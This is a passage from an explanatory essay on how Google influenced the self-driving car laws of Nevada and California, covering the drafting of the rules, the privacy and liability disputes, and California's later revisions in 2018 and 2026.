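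By March 2017 the California DMV had changed its approach, and its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2017) proposed a separate permit for testing vehicles that do not require a driver. The final rules allowed both driverless testing and public use, and the DMV could issue permits under them from April 2, 2018, according to CalChamber's *State OKs Driverless Testing, Public Use Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*. This was more than three years after the statutory deadline. By then Google's project had become Waymo, and 50 companies held permits to test with a driver.

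The California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes the precautions that the 2018 rules required in place of a person in the driver's seat. A driverless test car needed a communication link to a remote operator, who could follow its location and status and talk to its passengers. The company testing the car had to tell local authorities where and when it would test, and give the police a plan for dealing with the car. It also had to define the conditions in which the car was designed to drive, and had to meet industry standards against cyberattacks. To charge passengers, the company needed a deployment permit, which required it to certify that its vehicles could obey the rules of the road.

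The rules gave Waymo a legal way to run the service that Goldwater had described to Nevada's legislators in 2011, in which a car arrives empty and takes its passenger to work. Waymo also needed approval from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services separately. Its cars drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, more than half of them with passengers. By September 2025 the company was providing over a million passenger trips a month in the state.

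### The 2026 revision

Problems on the street exposed gaps in the 2018 rules. The DMV's only formal penalty was to suspend or revoke a permit. When robotaxis from General Motors' Cruise blocked emergency responders and froze at intersections in August 2023, the department had to negotiate a voluntary 50 percent cut in the company's fleet. That October a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another driver knocked the person into its path. The DMV then withdrew Cruise's permission to operate without a driver, amid claims that the company had misrepresented the crash.

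On April 28, 2026, the DMV adopted new rules that let it respond in smaller steps. It can now limit a company's fleet size, speeds and locations, or the weather in which its cars may drive, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The rules also allow autonomous trucks of more than 10,000 pounds, which California had excluded. They don't change the Public Utilities Commission's robotaxi requirements, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

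The new duties to emergency services may matter most for Waymo. A company must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, and must direct its cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's message. During a power outage in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars had stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, and dispatchers had called the company 31 times to get vehicles moved. One call spent 53 minutes on hold, the California Assembly reported.

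The revision also abolished disengagement reports. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) argues that they "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because companies had to report even routine and precautionary takeovers. The rules actually required companies to report only failures and takeovers needed for safety, but the DMV was right that the totals were hard to interpret. Companies must instead report system failures in which a test driver had to step in, hard braking during tests, and every time a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and a person has to drive it away. Reports on stuck cars and total mileage also cover vehicles in public service. Disengagement reports had covered only test vehicles, so they excluded Waymo's commercial fleet.

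Two issues that Cornwell raised in 2012 returned in these rules. Before a company can deploy an ordinary car, it must now complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one. For a heavy truck, it must complete 500,000 miles at each stage. This again favors established companies such as Waymo, but a newcomer can get a permit and drive the miles on California's roads. The 10,000-mile condition in the April 2012 bill would have prevented that. The company must also submit a description of its safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk.

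A police officer who sees an empty car break a traffic law can now issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer. The manufacturer must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The notice carries no specified penalty, whereas a human driver who commits the same offense can be fined and eventually lose their license.

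## How much of the rules did Google write?

The accusation that Google wrote its own rules combines three claims: that the company proposed the laws, that it supplied their wording, and that the public was worse off as a result. Only the third would make this a case of regulatory capture, in which an agency serves the industry it regulates rather than the public. A company can propose a law, and even draft parts of it, without harming the public.

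### Who started the laws

Google was lobbying in both states before the bills were introduced. It hired Goldwater before Nevada's AB 511 existed, and it met Padilla the month before he introduced California's SB 1298. Nevada's governor and other officials took test rides and came away enthusiastic. The Associated Press reported that AB 511 then moved too quickly for carmakers, its most likely opponents, to influence it.

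In their 2017 article "Regulatory Entrepreneurship", the legal scholars Elizabeth Pollman and Jordan Barry use that term for companies that make changing the law a significant part of their business plan. Uber and Airbnb, two leading examples, grew in legal gray areas and then mobilized their customers against restrictions. Google fits the definition but used only some of these tactics. It had tested its cars in California without a special law, but it had no customers to mobilize and went to legislators before it had anything to sell.

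Google's spending on the campaign was modest for a company of its size. The clearest figure is the $140,000 it paid for Ross's services in Sacramento. BuzzFeed News' *How Google Bought Legislation to Let Driverless Cars on California Highways* also reports $64,000 for state senate candidates and more than $8 million in federal campaign contributions. The federal figure seems to be a mistake, since federal law bars companies from giving money directly to candidates. KQED more credibly reported that Google spent $8.95 million in the first half of 2012 on lobbying federal officials, about many issues besides the car. Google had also given $25,900 each to Jerry Brown and to Meg Whitman, the Republican he defeated, which looks more like an attempt to build general goodwill than payment for a bill.

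Google spent $10.7 million lobbying California's government in three months of 2024, when it was fighting a proposal to make it pay news outlets (CalMatters, 2024). That is about 76 times what Ross's services cost over ten months, so money explains little of Google's success in 2012. The rides, the technical knowledge and the possibility that Google would take its work elsewhere probably mattered more.

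### Drafting Nevada's rules

AB 511 left most of the detail to Nevada's DMV, so Google's best chance to supply wording came after the bill passed. Breslow, the department's director, had a long-standing interest in driverless cars, which went back to an exhibit he saw at the World's Fair in New York in 1964. He shelved other projects and moved money within the department to avoid asking for the $200,000 needed to research and write the rules. The Associated Press reported that his staff panicked at first because they had only months to regulate a technology they did not know.

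Breslow credited David Estrada, Google X's legal director, with suggestions that made the rules far shorter and less burdensome. Breslow meant this as praise, so it is hard to dismiss as a critic's exaggeration. But the Associated Press did not say which requirements Estrada had talked the department out of.

Smith, the Stanford scholar, described a drafting session where car industry representatives made suggestions and Google, rather than the DMV, responded. "It wasn't always clear who was leading," he said. He thought both Google and the DMV felt the rules were theirs. This is one observer's account of one meeting, but it agrees with what Breslow said about Estrada.

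An early draft survives, dated October 6, 2011, in the Nevada Department of Motor Vehicles' *Proposed Regulation of the Department of Motor Vehicles* (2011). It differs from the rules that took effect the following March in several ways:

| Subject | Draft, October 2011 | Adopted rules, March 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Surety bond for testing | $1 million | $1–3 million, by fleet size |
| Earlier autonomous driving | 10,000 miles | 10,000 miles, in varied conditions |
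| Crash reports during testing | None | Within 10 business days |
| Sensor data from before a crash | 30 seconds | 30 seconds, kept for three years |
| People in a test car | Two, both in front | Two, unless the DMV approves otherwise |
| Company's assurance | The technology is safe | Each car is safe, to the best of its knowledge |
| Legal driver of an empty car | The technology | The person who engaged it |

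Most of these changes made the rules stricter, but the more flexible rule on who sat in the car and the weaker assurance of safety favored the companies. The change in who counted as the legal driver could have suited Google, because it made a customer rather than the technology answerable for a traffic offense. It also gave the police a person to cite, and neither text identifies who asked for the change.

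The comparison cannot test Breslow's statement because it starts with the October draft. The governor had signed AB 511 in June, leaving more than three months for discussions before then. If Estrada persuaded officials to drop a requirement in that time, the draft would not show it. The draft also already allowed what Google most wanted, the sale to the public of cars that could drive with nobody inside.

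The Nevada DMV attached a statement to the final rules that lists who commented on them. The department held workshops on December 19 and 20, 2011, and a hearing on February 3, 2012. Fifteen people attended the workshops and three testified. Twelve attended the hearing and seven testified. Google sent written comments both times, as did State Farm and the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, a trade group. The other written comments came from a second carmakers' group, a parts maker, two more insurance organizations and one private citizen from Caltech. No consumer or road safety group sent written comments.

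Google was therefore one of several companies that took part before the draft was ready. The department sent its notices directly to the "industry stakeholders who participated in the development of the draft regulations." But it rejected several of the carmakers' requests. Some wanted an exemption for vehicles that met federal safety standards, and the department replied that no federal standards for autonomous vehicles existed. Some objected to requiring a separate crash recorder. The department kept that requirement and, after the February hearing, extended the time companies had to keep the data from two years to three. The statement does not record what Google asked for.

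The DMV shared Google's optimism. Without citing any data, it predicted a steady reduction in crashes and deaths and called the technology "truly a safety device to protect and save lives." State procedure required the DMV to describe the rules' benefits, so some enthusiasm was to be expected. Still, it had accepted Google's main argument three months before its own examiners rode in the car.

Some of Nevada's wording reappeared in California's SB 1298. The bill's passage on crash recorders, reproduced by LegiScan, is almost identical to the one in Nevada's rules, including the requirement to store the data in a "read-only format". Both states also exclude nearly the same list of driver-assistance systems, from blind spot warnings to "traffic jam and queuing" assistance. Google promoted both laws and may have brought the text to California. But police and insurers had asked for the recorder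 in Nevada, so the shared wording doesn't prove that Google wrote it.

### The argument over empty cars

In California, the best evidence of Google's influence is that it managed to keep a provision in SB 1298 letting cars operate without a person inside. Howard Posner, who analyzed the bill for the Assembly's transportation committee, objected to the provision. He thought legislators should wait until the technology was ready. In his June 2012 analysis, he predicted that a future legislature would "almost certainly" authorize driverless cars once tests with drivers had shown they were safe.

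Posner also wanted an independent body, such as the highway patrol or a transportation institute at Berkeley, to develop the testing standards and evaluate the results. At that point, the bill only required manufacturers to certify that they had tested their technology on public roads. Posner wrote that this gave "no assurance that the technology is in any way safe or effective."

Ross opposed removing the driverless provision when the committee met on June 25. He said the provision was 75 percent of what companies like Google wanted to achieve, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Google Says California Legislators Could Drive Away Robotic Cars*. He argued that Nevada and Florida had already left open the possibility of driverless cars, and that California would be telling companies to go somewhere else if it removed the provision.

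The provision stayed. Posner later told the Associated Press he heard back that Padilla did not want to remove it, "which in my mind meant Google was not willing to do that." Padilla replied that Google's high profile had helped the bill but that his office was "always going to have the final say."

Posner was right about Google's position, since Ross had stated it in public. It is less certain that Padilla was merely following the company. He had his own reasons to want the industry in California, so he could have agreed with Google without taking instructions from it. He also accepted limits. IT World Canada reported that, a week after the hearing, he presented the amendments on notifying the legislature and delaying approvals.

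Legislators gained more control over empty cars than the June version of the bill had offered. That version required a licensed driver until federal or state standards existed, but the requirement would have expired on January 1, 2017, even if nobody had written any. The final law had no such expiry date and let the DMV require a driver. The role of Posner's independent evaluator, however, shrank. According to his analysis of the August 20 version, the bill still called for an outside body to develop standards. Four days later, the bill only allowed the DMV to consult one, although the DMV now had to satisfy itself that the cars were safe.

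### Consumer Watchdog's campaign

Consumer Watchdog was the main critic of SB 1298 on privacy. It had been following Google for years and received a $100,000 grant in 2008 to monitor the company, according to Autoblog's *Is your privacy safe inside Google's driverless car* (2012).

In May 2012 the group's president, Jamie Court, asked the Assembly's speaker to amend the bill "to ban all data collection by autonomous cars," the Los Angeles Times' *Self-drive autos raise privacy concerns* reported. This first demand was impractical because a self-driving car has to collect data about its surroundings to drive. By June the group had a better proposal. A car would gather only the data it needed to operate and keep it only as long as necessary, and a company would need the customer's explicit consent to use the data for anything else, such as advertising.

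In his analysis, Posner questioned how a manufacturer would determine which data were necessary. He suggested that companies instead tell buyers what their cars collected, so that buyers could decide whether to accept it. The legislature adopted this idea. In a letter asking Governor Brown to veto the bill, John Simpson of Consumer Watchdog called the result "completely insufficient" because it gave users no control over what the cars gathered or how companies used it. His description of the law was accurate. A buyer who learned that the car recorded every trip could only decline to buy it. The law also didn't require companies to tell passengers who hired a car what it collected.

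Simpson argued that Google did not deserve the benefit of the doubt. Its business depended on using personal information to sell advertising, and its Street View mapping cars had collected emails and other data from private wireless networks. A federal regulator had fined Google $25,000 for obstructing its investigation into this. These were good reasons for a legal limit on the use of data. The proposed limit on keeping data was harder to reconcile with the crash recorder, which stored information for investigators long after the car needed it. But legislators could have written an exception.

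According to Simpson in *Google cars data collection warrant scrutiny*, Google and Padilla refused an amendment limiting data collection to what the car needed. Legislators never had to choose between the amendment and the bill. Google got the lighter rule, but the committee's own analyst had proposed it.

### Who pays when a converted car crashes?

Carmakers had a different complaint. Google made its test cars by adding its technology to Toyotas and Lexuses, and if one crashed, the injured person might sue the original manufacturer as well as Google. "Who's going to get sued? We are," Gene Erbin, a lobbyist for the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, told California senators in April 2012, according to *Automakers put speed bump in front of bill on driverless cars* (McGreevy, 2012).

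Nevada's DMV had already rejected a request for liability protection, saying that courts would settle such cases on their facts, as they did with other defective products. In California, the carmakers came closer to getting it. The Assembly's transportation committee approved SB 1298 in July on the condition that work continue on the liability wording. According to an analysis for the Assembly's appropriations committee, the August 7 version contained three clauses on liability: existing law on conversions would apply, a carmaker that had helped with a conversion would get no relief, and the bill itself would not make conversions "reasonably foreseeable" to the original manufacturer. Foreseeability mattered because courts can hold a manufacturer responsible for some alterations that it should have expected.

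The summary of the August 20 version no longer included the clauses. Posner wrote in his final analysis that the parties "were unable to agree on a formula that met one another's needs."

California's statute contains no clause on liability for conversions, so it neither made carmakers liable nor protected them, and ordinary product liability law continued to apply. Later accounts of the outcome differ. The Associated Press wrote that trial lawyers had successfully lobbied "to keep automakers on the hook", which could suggest that the law made carmakers liable. In 2013 a representative of the Alliance told Nevada senators that it wanted language parallel to that of California and Florida on testing and on liability for conversions, which could suggest that California's law protected carmakers. However, the Alliance had complained on the day of the signing that the law gave it no protection,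 according to *Drive Toward Autonomous Cars Shouldn’t Be So Automatic, Critics Warn*, a trade press article reposted by Consumer Watchdog.

The carmakers did better when they returned to Nevada. Senate Bill 313, sponsored by Senator Mo Denis, proposed that a manufacturer remain liable for defects that existed before another company converted the car, and that the converting company be liable for accidents the conversion caused. Alfredo Alonso, who represented the Alliance, said it was still working on the wording with trial lawyers. He also asked for a $5 million bond to prevent "laypeople from creating autonomous vehicles in their garages," according to the minutes of the Nevada Legislature. Like Nevada's 10,000-mile rule, a higher bond would burden a newcomer much more than a large company.

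Goldwater did not say whether Google supported the bill. He told the committee that his client had not finished its legal analysis, and he asked to keep working with the sponsor. The Senate passed the bill by 20 to 0 and the Assembly by 39 to 1, and the governor approved it on June 2, 2013, according to the Nevada Legislature's *SB313* (2013). Nevada's 2013 statutes include a section titled "Manufacturer not liable for certain damages". Google had brought Nevada its first self-driving car law two years earlier, and its rivals had now changed that law to shift some of the risk onto companies like Google.

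Washington, D.C. also protected the original manufacturer of a converted vehicle from liability unless the defect was present before the conversion, according to the law reproduced in PocketLaw's *Vehicle conversion limited liability of original manufacturer* (2013). The Michigan Legislature's *Act No. 251* did much the same.

California's DMV later put language suggested by General Motors into its proposed rules. Consumer Watchdog said the language would have let manufacturers escape liability for crashes, and the department removed it after the group objected. There is no comparable record linking a particular sentence of the 2012 rules to Google.

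### Was the public worse off?

Google's defenders can point out that officials had to learn about the technology from somebody. Urmson told the Associated Press that "very few people deeply understand" it, and Nevada's DMV admitted it lacked the expertise to write technical standards. NHTSA had not begun to write any, and Posner expected the writing to take years. Waiting for neutral experts would have left companies free to test without a bond or a duty to report crashes.

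This is a good argument for consulting Google, but not for letting the company answer for the regulator at a drafting session or choose the route for its own driving test. Nevada's DMV could also have sought out engineers with no stake in the outcome, as California's law later encouraged that state's DMV to do.

The public gained some protection in both states compared with having no rules, but it is harder to say whether it lost protection that officials would otherwise have provided. Breslow's remark implies that Nevada's rules would have been tougher without Estrada, but longer rules are not always safer, and nobody has identified the requirements that were dropped. The losses are clearer in California, where the public got neither limits on the use of personal data nor a guaranteed independent review of the tests.

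Neither law prevented the state from adopting stricter rules later. California's DMV proposed some in its 2015 draft, which Google opposed. By then the department relied less on Google's explanations, because its testing rules required every permit holder to report crashes and disengagements.
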